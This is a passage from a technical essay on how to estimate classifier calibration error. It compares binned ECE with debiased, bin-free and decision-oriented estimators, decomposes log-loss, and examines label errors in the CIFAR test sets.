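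Roelofs and colleagues then drew artificial test sets from the fitted curves. They drew each artificial image's confidence from the beta distribution and marked the image correct with the probability given by the accuracy curve. They computed the binned error with 15 bins on 1,000 such sets and defined the bias as the difference between the average result and the known true value. Like Kumar and colleagues, they used root-mean-square gaps, so their figures are higher than the corresponding ECE.

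The artificial networks resembled the real ones only roughly. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the binned error was 0.067 on the real outputs and averaged 0.084 on the simulated ones. The simulated values were 21% to 39% higher than the real ones for the four CIFAR-10 networks and 7% to 15% lower for the four CIFAR-100 networks. This mismatch does not invalidate the measured bias, because the simulation compares each estimate with the true error of the same artificial network, but the exact amounts should not be applied to the real networks.

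The bias could be positive or negative, depending on the number of bins and images. Adding bins did not always bring the estimate closer to the true value, and the best number of bins grew with the size of the test set. The variance fell with more images but did not clearly depend on the number of bins, which agrees with the formula for the standard deviation above.

In a separate experiment, Roelofs and colleagues kept the distribution of confidence fixed and varied the true error. The bias was largest for a perfectly calibrated model, whose estimated error could be 0.02 too high even with 5,000 images. The binomial calculation gives nearly the same figure. For root-mean-square gaps and equal-width bins, the bin sizes cancel and the expected squared error is the sum of $p(1-p)/N$ over the bins. With 15 bins between 0 and 1, this is about $15/(6 \times 5{,}000) = 0.0005$, whose square root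 is 0.022. With only 200 images, a measured error of 0.12 could mean a true error of 0.05 or 0.08, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

In the same study, detecting a true calibration error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 images at a false alarm rate of 5%. With fewer than 500 images, the error had to exceed 0.10 to be detected. The confidences in this test were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes detection harder than on CIFAR-10, where most predictions are nearly certain and contribute little noise. Still, the CIFAR test sets have 10,000 images each, and the differences in calibration error discussed here are often far below 0.02.

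Finally, Roelofs and colleagues used binned ECE to choose the best of three recalibration methods, including temperature scaling, for each of the ten networks, and compared these choices with those based on the fitted curves. The choices agreed for two of the four CIFAR-10 networks, one of the four CIFAR-100 networks and neither ImageNet network. Picking at random would produce about the same number of agreements. Ten networks are a small sample, and the fitted curves are only estimates of the truth, but the result gives little reason to trust ECE for choosing between methods that are all fairly well calibrated.

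### How many bins

More bins reduce cancellation but increase sampling error, so there should be a best number in between. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived how it depends on the number of images. They split the distance between ECE and the true calibration error into a part due to binning and a part due to the finite sample, and bounded each. For $B$ equal-width bins and $n$ test images,

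$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{TCE} - \text{ECE}\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}.$$

The constant $L$ limits how steeply accuracy can change with confidence. If $L = 2$, an increase of 0.01 in confidence can change accuracy by at most 0.02. This smoothness assumption excludes Kumar and colleagues' worst case. The binning term shrinks as the bins get narrower, and the sampling term grows with the square root of $B/n$, as in the calculation for calibrated networks.

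The sum is smallest when $B$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$, and the bound then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. Halving the bound therefore requires eight times as many images, whereas halving the standard error of an average requires four times as many. Futami and Fujisawa point out that no method can achieve a better rate under the same assumption. If accuracy changes more smoothly than they assume, other methods can improve on this rate, but binning cannot.

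For 10,000 images, $n^{1/3}$ is about 21.5, so the commonly used 10 to 20 bins are of the right order. The formula does not give an exact number because the best $B$ also depends on $L$, which nobody knows. With $L = 1$, the bound is smallest at about 49 bins. A perfectly calibrated network has no calibration errors to cancel within a bin, so one bin would be best, and Roelofs and colleagues found that four or fewer bins worked best in that case.

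The bounds are also far too loose to correct a published value. With 15 bins, 10,000 images and $L = 1$, the binning term is 0.133 and the sampling term is 0.046, while the values to be corrected are below 0.01. The sampling term must hold for every possible network, including those that are right only half the time, so it is about seven times the 0.007 computed for an accuracy of 0.95. The analysis does establish the direction of each error and how fast it shrinks. Since the two errors have opposite signs, ECE is on average neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true calibration error.

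Futami and Fujisawa treat only two-class problems and leave the extension to more classes open. However, Kumar and colleagues note that top-label calibration can be treated as a two-class problem, in which the predicted class is either correct or incorrect. Futami and Fujisawa's argument should therefore carry over to the ECE that papers report on CIFAR.

### When the bias reverses a ranking

The bias of ECE depends on a network's accuracy, the distribution of its confidences and its true calibration error. These differ between methods, so the bias need not cancel when their ECE values are compared. Ashukha and colleagues give this as one reason why the ECE values of different models may not be comparable.

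Binning can change how two networks rank on expected calibration error, as in this example with 10,000 images and equal-width bins. Network A is perfectly calibrated. It has 8,000 images in the top bin, with an accuracy of 0.99, and 200 in each of ten lower bins, with an accuracy of 0.7. Network B is more accurate but slightly overconfident. It has 9,000 images in the top bin, with a confidence of 0.996 and an accuracy of 0.995, and 100 in each of ten lower bins, where its confidence and accuracy are both 0.7.

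| Network | Accuracy | True calibration error | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.2% | 0 | 0.0059 |
| B | 96.6% | 0.0009 | 0.0046 |

Network A is better calibrated, but B has the lower ECE on average because fewer of B's images are in the bins where chance has the most effect. Training each network many times and averaging the results would make this wrong order look more certain instead of correcting it.

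ECE comparisons are more reliable between networks with equal accuracy. Suppose a network like B and an ensemble of several copies of it are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated, but the ensemble has 1,000 fewer images in the top bin and 1,000 more in the lower ones. The expected ECE is then 0.0042 for the single network and 0.0046 for the ensemble. For methods of similar accuracy scored on the same images with the same bins, unequal bias is therefore a problem mainly when their ECE values differ by less than about 0.001. Chance variation can still reverse somewhat larger differences.

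Sampling error cannot explain the largest differences in published tables. On CIFAR-100 with PreResNet-164, SWAG had an ECE of 0.0587 and SWAG-Diagonal 0.0239. With 20 bins and an accuracy of 80%, sampling error would give a perfectly calibrated network an expected ECE of at most 0.014, and the bias is smaller for networks whose confidence truly differs from their accuracy. The two methods differ by 0.035, so SWAG was very probably worse calibrated in that experiment.

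Changing the bins can reverse the ranking of methods in practice. Ashukha and colleagues compared ensembling methods for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100 with a variant of ECE that covers all classes, ignores very small probabilities and puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. After they gave each method its best temperature, only small differences in calibration remained, and the order of the methods changed with the number of bins and the cutoff for small probabilities.

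*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports that, on ImageNet, bin size can reverse the conclusion about whether more accurate models are better or worse calibrated, especially when the models' accuracies differ widely. However, the broad relationships between model families were similar under all the calibration measures in that study.

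## The view that calibration error is worth keeping with a better estimator

The biases of binned ECE arise when researchers estimate calibration error from a finite test set, and calibration error may still be worth knowing. Those who want to keep it argue that researchers should use a better estimator, because users need calibrated probabilities and no other score measures calibration alone.

Log-loss cannot replace calibration error. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* that a proper score can be well above zero even when calibration is perfect. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has a log-loss of 0.693.

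Calibration error also limits how much a user can lose by trusting the probabilities. Suppose a user accepts a classifier's prediction if its confidence is at least 0.8. Accepting a wrong prediction gives a loss of 0.8 and rejecting a right one gives a loss of 0.2, so accepting is better exactly when the prediction has at least an 80% chance of being right. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average loss from trusting the confidences as they are exceeds the average loss under the best possible correction by at most the true calibration error. If that error is 0.02, no recalibration could reduce the user's average loss by more than 0.02 per image. The same limit holds for any other threshold t, with losses of t for accepting a wrong prediction and 1 − t for rejecting a right one.

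### Repairs that keep the bins

The simplest repair is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of images. Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that these gave more accurate estimates than equal-width bins for every binned estimator. Equal-mass bins avoid the problem of bins with only a few images, but they become wide where predictions are rare. Most predictions on CIFAR-10 are nearly certain, so one or two bins may cover almost all the lower confidences, and overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within them. Random variation also still inflates the estimate, because the estimator uses the absolute value of the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin.

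Squaring the gaps makes it possible to remove the effect of chance. In a bin of $n$ images with true accuracy $p$, the expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus $p(1-p)/n$. The debiased estimator, which Roelofs and colleagues trace to two papers from 2012, estimates the part due to chance and subtracts it. For $N$ images, a standard form is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\left[\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m| - 1}\right].$$

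For a calibrated bin of 100 images with confidence 0.7, chance adds 0.0021 to the squared gap on average, and the correction removes the same amount on average. The corrected estimate can be negative, and errors of opposite sign still cancel within a bin. Because it measures squared gaps, readers cannot compare it directly with an ECE. Taking the square root puts it on a similar scale but brings back some bias.

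Roelofs and colleagues proposed the monotone sweep, which chooses the number of equal-mass bins from the data. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They reason that a network trained to minimise log-loss should be more accurate when it is more confident, so a fall between neighbouring bins probably means that the bins have become too small to measure accuracy reliably.

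In their test of choosing a recalibration method, ordinary binned ECE agreed with the fitted curves for three of the ten networks, and the sweep agreed for seven. Those seven were all four CIFAR-10 networks and three of the four CIFAR-100 networks, but neither ImageNet network. The sample is small, but this is direct evidence that a better estimator can lead to better choices on CIFAR. In the simulations, the sweep did better for miscalibrated networks and the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated ones, so a researcher would need some idea of how well calibrated a network is before choosing between them.

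### Counting every class

Top-label ECE ignores all probabilities except the largest. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues proposed measures that use the others too. Their adaptive calibration error sorts the probabilities for each class $k$ into $R$ equal-mass bins and averages the gaps over bins and classes:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\text{acc}(r,k) - \text{conf}(r,k)\bigr|.$$

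Here $\text{acc}(r,k)$ is the share of images in the bin that belong to class $k$, and $\text{conf}(r,k)$ is their average predicted probability for that class. Most predicted class probabilities are almost zero, so they fill most of the bins and hide larger errors. The thresholded version leaves out probabilities below a cutoff such as 0.01.

Separating the classes can change how much a recalibration method seems to help. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, it lowered ECE from 0.0245 to 0.0070. When Nixon and colleagues computed ECE separately for each class, the error fell only from 0.0301 to 0.0212. Pooled ECE makes histogram binning look better than it is because the method corrects the same pooled bins that ECE measures.

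They then ranked eight recalibration methods for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under 32 measures, one for each combination of five yes-or-no choices. The table lists the ranks of three methods under seven of the measures. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy.

| Measure | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 1 | 5 | 6 |
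| ECE with equal-mass bins | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| ECE with squared gaps | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| ECE by class | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ECE by class with squared gaps | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Adaptive calibration error | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Thresholded adaptive error | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Temperature scaling came first under only four of the 32 measures. Like ordinary ECE, all four used equal-width bins, considered only the top probability, and pooled the classes. Squaring the gaps in classwise ECE moved classwise histogram binning from first place to last. Part of this instability in the rankings may be noise, since recalibrated networks often differ little and ranks do not show the size of the differences.

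Nixon and colleagues also varied the number of bins from 10 to 50. The average correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, and class conditioning raised it from 0.41 to 0.55. They recommend equal-mass bins, class conditioning and squared gaps, but the evidence for squared gaps is mixed. Across ten CIFAR-10 models, measures with squared gaps agreed with one another more than those with absolute gaps (0.60 compared with 0.43), but their rankings depended more on the number of bins. These correlations don't show which measure is most accurate, because a stable ranking can be consistently wrong.

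Ashukha and colleagues used thresholded adaptive error on CIFAR-100 and found that the ranking of ensembling methods changed with the cutoff and the number of bins. They concluded that the measure can help assess one model's calibration but is not reliable for comparing models. The cutoff may be part of the problem because it selects different predictions for different methods. Methods that spread more probability over unlikely classes have more predictions above it.

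### Estimates without bins

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate sorts predictions by confidence and keeps a running total of their errors. The error is 1 minus the confidence for a correct prediction and minus the confidence for a wrong one. The estimate is the total's largest distance from zero, divided by the number of images. For a network that is overconfident at every level, the estimate roughly equals average confidence minus accuracy, which is also the ECE. If the network is underconfident at low confidence and overconfident at high confidence, the total rises and then falls, so the estimate is smaller than the true calibration error.

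Chance affects this estimate too. For a perfectly calibrated network with accuracy $p$, the running total is a random walk, and the expected estimate is at most about $1.25\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At an accuracy of 0.95 on 10,000 images this is 0.0027, less than half the corresponding limit for ECE with 15 bins.

Kernel estimates replace bins with weighted averages in which predictions of similar confidence count most. The researcher must still choose how quickly the weights fall off, which matters in the same way as bin width. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), kernels have an advantage over bins for full-vector calibration but share some of the limitations of bins.

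In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber sort the predictions by confidence, multiply each error by the next one and average the products. Neighbouring predictions have nearly the same true gap between confidence and accuracy, but their chance errors are independent, so the product averages roughly the squared gap, without the extra $p(1-p)$ that comes from squaring a single error. The method needs no bins or other settings, and its estimate never exceeds the squared calibration error on average.

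The drawback is that the ranking method's estimate is noisy. For a calibrated network with confidence 0.95 on all 10,000 images, its standard deviation is about 0.0005, which is the square of a gap of 0.022. The debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins has a standard deviation of about 0.00003, the square of a gap of 0.005. The ranking method would therefore miss most of the miscalibration at issue among good CIFAR-10 networks. Chatterjee and Barber also restate a proof that no estimator can be accurate for every data distribution, however large the test set, so every method has to assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

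Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error by trying to correct it. They fit a recalibration method on part of the test set and apply it to the rest. For two classes, let $f$ be the predicted probability of the positive class, $Y$ the outcome (1 or 0) and $g$ the corrected probability. Their estimate is the average over the remaining examples of

$$\text{sign}(g - f)\,(Y - f).$$

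If the correction always goes in the right direction, the average equals the true calibration error, even if the size of the correction is wrong. A correction in the wrong direction lowers the average, so the expected estimate never exceeds the true value.

They tested 17 two-class estimators on tabular data, drawing the labels from a fitted model so that they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that used the same examples to fit and to score, as binned ECE does, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. Versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. However, equal-mass binned ECE estimated the average absolute gap about as accurately as the default V-ECE, and estimators that reused the same examples were better at ranking the eight models on each dataset. A less biased estimator is therefore not always better for ranking methods, which is the main use of ECE in CIFAR papers.

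### Distance from calibration

All these methods try to estimate the true calibration error or its square, but Błasiok and colleagues question whether it is the right target. If two equally common images have labels 0 and 1, a model that gives both a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the probabilities shift to 0.499 and 0.501 respectively, the model has hardly changed, but each probability now belongs to only one image and the calibration error jumps to 0.499. Binned ECE is 0 with an odd number of bins and about 0.5 with an even number.

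They propose instead measuring the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is 0.001. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that the distance is continuous, so a small change in the predictions changes it only slightly.

The exact calibration distance depends on the images as well as on the predictions and labels. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The number of examples needed to estimate it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, and the number of possible photographs is enormous.

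Smooth calibration error is a practical approximation. Write $C$ for confidence and $A$ for correctness, which is 1 or 0. The measure is

$$\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(C)\,(A - C)\bigr],$$

where $w$ can be any function with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1 in either direction. Without the limit on the slope, $w$ could switch between −1 and 1 to match the sign of every gap, and the result would be the true calibration error. With the limit, opposite gaps at nearly the same confidence cancel. Błasiok and colleagues find the best $w$ for a test set by linear programming, so the method needs no bins.

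"A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration" proves that smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of a lower bound on a model's distance from the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, and that this distance is at most four times the square root of the lower bound. A smooth calibration error of 0.01 is therefore compatible with any distance between 0.005 and 0.57. The paper also shows that no measure computed only from predictions and labels can avoid a quadratic gap of this kind. The theory explains which measures behave sensibly, but its guarantees are too loose to rank methods on CIFAR.

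For practical use, Błasiok and colleagues recommend a kernel measure that combines the errors of every pair of predictions and gives less weight to pairs whose confidences are further apart. Their guarantee holds for the Laplace kernel but not for the Gaussian. They advise anyone who keeps binned ECE to add the average bin width, which makes the result an upper limit on the distance from calibration when the bins have equal width. With 15 bins this adds 0.067, several times the ECE of a well-calibrated CIFAR network.

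### Measures that help with decisions

Forecasts with a small distance from calibration can still lead to bad decisions when someone acts on a threshold. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which an event happens 75% of the time, and the forecast is just below 0.75 whenever it will happen and just above 0.75 whenever it will not. The forecasts are very close to the calibrated forecast of 0.75, but anyone who acts only at 0.75 or above makes the wrong choice every time.

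Their alternative, cutoff calibration error, considers every interval of confidence. For each interval, it adds up the errors of the predictions inside and divides by the total number of predictions, then it takes the largest absolute result across all intervals. Making decisions with the uncorrected probabilities adds at most twice this amount to the loss, compared with first applying the best correction that keeps the predictions in the same order. The total for an interval is the difference between two of the running totals in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate, so cutoff calibration error is at most twice that estimate. A small Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate therefore also limits the extra loss from decisions.

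Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, wanted a guarantee against every correction, including those that change the order of the predictions. They show that no measure can both give this guarantee to users who act on the exact probabilities and approach zero on large samples from a calibrated model. If every prediction in a sample has a different probability, some correction would have matched every outcome in hindsight. They propose that users round the probabilities before acting. Even binned ECE then provides a guarantee, because these users lose at most twice the ECE of the rounded predictions.

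For $T$ test examples from a calibrated model, the error bound for the paper's measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, is proportional to $T^{-1/2}\log T$, compared with the $T^{-1/3}$ already given for binned ECE. At 10,000 images, these expressions equal 0.092 and 0.046, respectively. Ignoring the unknown constants, the new measure's bound becomes the smaller one only with tens of millions of images. In the paper's experiments, the new measure had the smallest estimation variance in most settings, so it may do better in practice than the bound implies.

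### A test of several estimators on CIFAR-100

In *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rodrigo Pereira David checked whether an advantage in ECE held under other estimators. David's method is related to Riemannian Laplace approximations, which follow curved regions of low loss instead of placing one Gaussian around the trained weights. The method traces a path of 40 points through weight space from a trained network and adds random variation at those points along 30 directions in which the loss curves steeply. It then averages the predictions of 25 sampled networks. David chose the amount of variation by log-loss on held-out images.

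The main comparison used five trained networks and 15 equal-width bins.

| Method | Accuracy | Log-loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3% | 1.040 | 0.096 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 74.3% | 0.960 | 0.028 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 74.4% | 1.040 | 0.096 |
| Dropout | 74.2% | 0.953 | 0.048 |
| Tubular Laplace | 74.4% | 0.951 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.805 | 0.017 |

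David then applied four estimators to three of the networks, using a version of the tubular method that recomputes the directions along the path.

| Method | ECE, equal-width | ECE, equal-mass | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Classwise ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0964 | 0.0964 | 0.0964 | 0.00262 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0295 | 0.0283 | 0.0170 | 0.00192 |
| Tubular Laplace | 0.0127 | 0.0128 | 0.0055 | 0.00196 |
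| Deep ensemble | 0.0178 | 0.0171 | 0.0127 | 0.00174 |

The tubular method had the lowest value under all three top-label estimators. The deep ensemble was best on classwise ECE, and temperature scaling also did slightly better than the tubular method there, so David limits the claim to top-label calibration. The badly calibrated single network had the same value under all three top-label estimators, as expected if it is overconfident at nearly every confidence level.

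The tubular method's lead over temperature scaling is much more secure than its lead over the deep ensemble. With 15 bins and an accuracy of 74%, a perfectly calibrated network would have an expected ECE of up to 0.0135, so the tubular method's ECE is indistinguishable from perfect calibration. The deep ensemble's ECE is only slightly above that limit. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate separates the two methods more clearly. The tubular method scored 0.0055, which is the upper limit on the expected value for a perfectly calibrated network, and the ensemble scored more than twice that.

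### The sceptics' reply

The deep ensemble in David's comparison was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the tubular method and had a much lower log-loss. Someone choosing by any of the three top-label estimators would still pick the tubular method. Sceptics argue that better estimators cannot solve this problem, because calibration is only one part of what makes a classifier good. For example, the classifier that answers "ship" to every picture has zero distance from calibration as well as zero ECE.

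Ashukha and colleagues go further and say that an infinite temperature would minimise ECE-like scores because it makes all predictions uniform. This is true of classwise ECE with equal-width bins on CIFAR-10, since a high enough temperature puts all the probabilities into one bin around 0.1. It is not true of top-label ECE, because raising the temperature doesn't change the predicted classes. A network with 95% accuracy would then have confidence near 0.1 and an ECE near 0.85.

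Two classifiers with equal accuracy and perfect top-label calibration can still differ greatly in usefulness. Supporters of calibration error can answer that they never meant it to measure overall quality and that papers should report accuracy beside it, but reporting both would not reveal this difference. Suppose someone keeps the tubular method's predicted classes but replaces every confidence with 0.744, its overall accuracy. Accuracy stays the same and the true top-label calibration error is zero, but the confidences no longer indicate which predictions are likely to be wrong, so a user could not use them to pick out doubtful images for a person to check.

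## What log-loss combines: calibration, discrimination and label noise

Unlike calibration error, log-loss usually gets worse when a network's confidences stop separating predictions likely to be wrong from those likely to be right. Expected log-loss is the sum of three terms: miscalibration, information in the image that the network fails to use, and uncertainty about the label that no network could remove.

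### Deriving the three terms

Take all the images that receive the same list of probabilities $s = (s_1, \dots, s_K)$, and let $c_k$ be the fraction of them that belong to class $k$. Their average log-loss is $-\sum_k c_k \ln s_k$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k c_k \ln c_k$ gives

$$-\sum_k c_k \ln s_k = \sum_k c_k \ln\frac{c_k}{s_k} \;-\; \sum_k c_k \ln c_k.$$

The first sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual class frequencies and the predicted ones, which is zero only if they match. The second part, called the refinement term, is the entropy $H(c)$ of the actual class frequencies. It is the log-loss that would remain if the network reported $c$ instead of $s$.

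Images that share a prediction can still differ from one another. Let $q(x)$ be the true class probabilities for image $x$. Then $c$ is the average of $q(x)$ over the images with that prediction. Entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of this average is at least the average entropy of the individual $q(x)$, and the difference is the average divergence between $q(x)$ and $c$. Averaging over all predictions, with capital letters for quantities that vary from image to image, gives

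$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log-loss}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(C \,\|\, S)}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, C)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,H(Q)}_{\text{label uncertainty}}.$$

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper scoring rules in general split into calibration and refinement terms. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the middle term the grouping loss, because it arises when a network groups different images under one prediction. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives the three-way split for every proper score and explains what can reduce each term. Recalibration can reduce only the calibration term. Reducing the grouping loss takes a network that keeps more of the information in the image. The third term, label noise,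 can fall only if the images themselves contain more information, as when a cat that is ambiguous at 32 by 32 pixels may be obvious in a larger photograph.

The miscalibration term depends on the full list of predicted probabilities, so it can be positive when top-label ECE is zero. For the earlier classifier that swaps its dog and frog probabilities, this term is 0.220, the whole difference between the log-losses of 1.118 and 0.898. Gruber and Buettner prove that for a ten-class model that can output every possible list of probabilities, some data distribution makes ECE, classwise calibration error and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error all zero while the root-mean-square distance between predicted and actual class probabilities is at least 0.94. The largest possible distance is 1.41.

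### Equal log-loss from different mixtures

Suppose images come in two equally common kinds, and the label is 1 for 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The lowest expected log-loss any classifier can achieve is then 0.325, which is the label uncertainty. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use this case to show how much information a calibrated classifier can lose. A classifier that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its log-loss is 0.693, of which 0.368 is lost information.

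Less extreme classifiers can reach the same log-loss for different reasons. The first one in the table identifies the kind of every image correctly but reports a confidence of 0.9902 when it should report 0.9. The second is calibrated but gets the kind wrong for one image in ten, so its predicted label matches the given label 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The third is a perfect classifier for a noisier task, in which only 82% of the images of each kind have the usual label.

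| Classifier | Accuracy | Miscalibration | Lost information | Label uncertainty | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | 0.146 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.471 |
| Confuses the two kinds | 82% | 0 | 0.146 | 0.325 | 0.471 |
| Perfect, on noisier labels | 82% | 0 | 0 | 0.471 | 0.471 |

Recalibration would lower the overconfident classifier's log-loss to 0.325 and would not help the other two. On a shared test set, label uncertainty is the same for every method, so it shifts all the expected log-losses equally and does not affect their order. It matters when comparing results across datasets or estimating how much further log-loss could fall.

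These terms are hard to measure. Gruber and Buettner note that the miscalibration term has no unbiased estimator in general, and separating lost information from label uncertainty requires the unknown $q(x)$. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that refinement equals the lowest expected log-loss that any function of the predictions can reach. The drop in log-loss after recalibration therefore estimates miscalibration, but usually underestimates it because practical methods search only some of the possible functions. For Guo and colleagues' ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, a single temperature lowered log-loss by 0.45, so miscalibration probably accounted for at least 0.45 of the original log-loss.

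Berta and colleagues tracked the two parts of log-loss, calibration error and refinement error, while a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The two errors reached their minimums at different epochs, and neither was at its minimum when validation log-loss was lowest. This may explain why Guo and colleagues saw test error fall while log-loss rose in a CIFAR-100 run.

Differences in log-loss between methods also largely reflect differences in accuracy. Among the models that Ashukha and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy and log-likelihood was above 0.86.

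### Uniform predictions and very high temperatures

When all classes are equally common, refinement equals $\ln K$ minus the information that the predictions carry about the label. On CIFAR-10, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log-loss}] = 2.303 - \text{information} + \text{miscalibration}.$$

Uniform predictions carry no information and have no miscalibration, so their log-loss is 2.303. Maddox and colleagues' SWA network had a log-loss of 0.1075, so its predictions must have carried about 2.195 of the possible 2.303 nats of information, or more if the network was miscalibrated.

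A simple example shows where Ashukha and colleagues' claim about infinite temperature holds. In it, a network classifies 95% of the images correctly, and on every image it gives the nine classes it doesn't predict equal logits and its predicted class a logit 10 higher.

| Temperature | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9996 | 95% | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 1.94 | 0.950 | 95% | 0 | 0.308 |
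| 10 | 0.232 | 95% | 0.718 | 1.511 |
| 1,000 | 0.1009 | 95% | 0.849 | 2.294 |
| Infinite | 0.1 | 10% | 0 | 2.303 |

ECE climbs towards 0.85 as the temperature rises and falls to zero only at infinite temperature, where all ten classes tie and the predicted class no longer depends on the image. The last row is calculated as if the tie always goes to the same class. Log-loss rises smoothly towards 2.303.

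For classwise ECE, whether the claim holds depends on the bins. At a temperature of 1,000, this network gives every class a probability of either 0.0999 or 0.1009. With 15 equal-width bins, both values fall in the bin from 0.067 to 0.133, and the error is almost zero because each class makes up a tenth of the test set. With 10 or 20 bins, a boundary at 0.1 separates the two values, and the classwise error is about 0.17 if the network predicts each class equally often. Infinite temperature is therefore optimal for models with constant predictions, but a large finite temperature does not reliably produce a low calibration error.

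### The weight of rare confident errors

If a network gives the true class of one image a probability of 0.000001, that image has a loss of 13.8 and adds 0.0014 to the average over 10,000 images. Temperature scaling lowered the log-loss of Maddox and colleagues' SWA network on CIFAR-10 by 0.0011, which is less than one such image adds.

Raising the correct class's probability from 0.000001 to 0.001 would halve the image's loss to 6.9 and lower the test log-loss by 0.0007. ECE would change by at most about 0.0000001, because the network would still be almost certain of a wrong answer. The Brier score would barely change either, since the image adds about 0.0002 to it in both cases.

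This sensitivity also helps explain why ensembles do well on log-loss. An ensemble of $S$ members gives the true class at least $1/S$ of the probability that its best member gives it. The ensemble's loss on an image therefore exceeds that member's loss by at most $\ln S$, which is 1.6 for five members. If one member gives the true class 0.05 and the other four give it 0.000001, the members' average loss is 11.7, but the ensemble's is 4.6. A few such images could account for a noticeable part of an ensemble's advantage.

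Log-loss penalises confident errors heavily. This is reasonable if the label is right, because someone who trusted a probability of one in a million could take a very large risk. But if the label is wrong, log-loss penalises networks that recognised the image correctly.

### Wrong labels in the test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten test sets for wrong labels. For each CIFAR test set, they used a network's predictions on images held out from its training to estimate how often images of one class carried another class's label, and flagged the most suspicious images. For each flagged image, five crowd workers chose the recorded label, the label the algorithm suggested, both or neither. An image counted as mislabeled if fewer than three workers accepted the recorded label.

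| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged images | 275 | 2,235 |
| Errors | 54 (0.54%) | 585 (5.85%) |
| Majority chose the suggested label | 18 | 318 |
| Majority chose both labels | 0 | 20 |
| Majority chose neither label | 4 | 37 |
| No majority | 32 | 210 |

More than half of the CIFAR-10 cases are images on which the workers could not agree, so "ambiguous" describes them better than "wrong". The totals are still lower bounds, because Northcutt and colleagues did not check the CIFAR images that the algorithm did not flag. On ImageNet, experts checked a sample of unflagged images and found problems with 16% of them, which raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%.

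If a network gives a probability of 0.001 to the recorded label of each of the 54 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, they add 0.037 to its log-loss, about a third of the SWA network's total of 0.1075. On CIFAR-100, 585 such images would add 0.404. Suteu and Şerban's fine-tuned vision transformer had a total log-loss of only 0.247, so the probabilities it gave these images' recorded labels must have had a geometric mean of at least 0.015. This is plausible because, as Northcutt and colleagues found, most mislabelling in common benchmarks is systematic, and a network can learn which mistakes labellers tend to make.

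Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting or removing the wrong labels did not change how 13 CIFAR-10 networks ranked by accuracy. But on the images whose labels could be corrected, the networks that agreed most with the original labels agreed least with the corrected ones. VGG-11, for example, did better on the corrected labels than the larger VGG-19. CIFAR-10 has only 18 such images, so this is weak evidence by itself, but the same reversal appeared among 34 networks on 1,428 ImageNet images. These comparisons use accuracy, which counts every image equally, whereas log-loss can give mislabelled images far more influence.

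### Scoring against human label distributions

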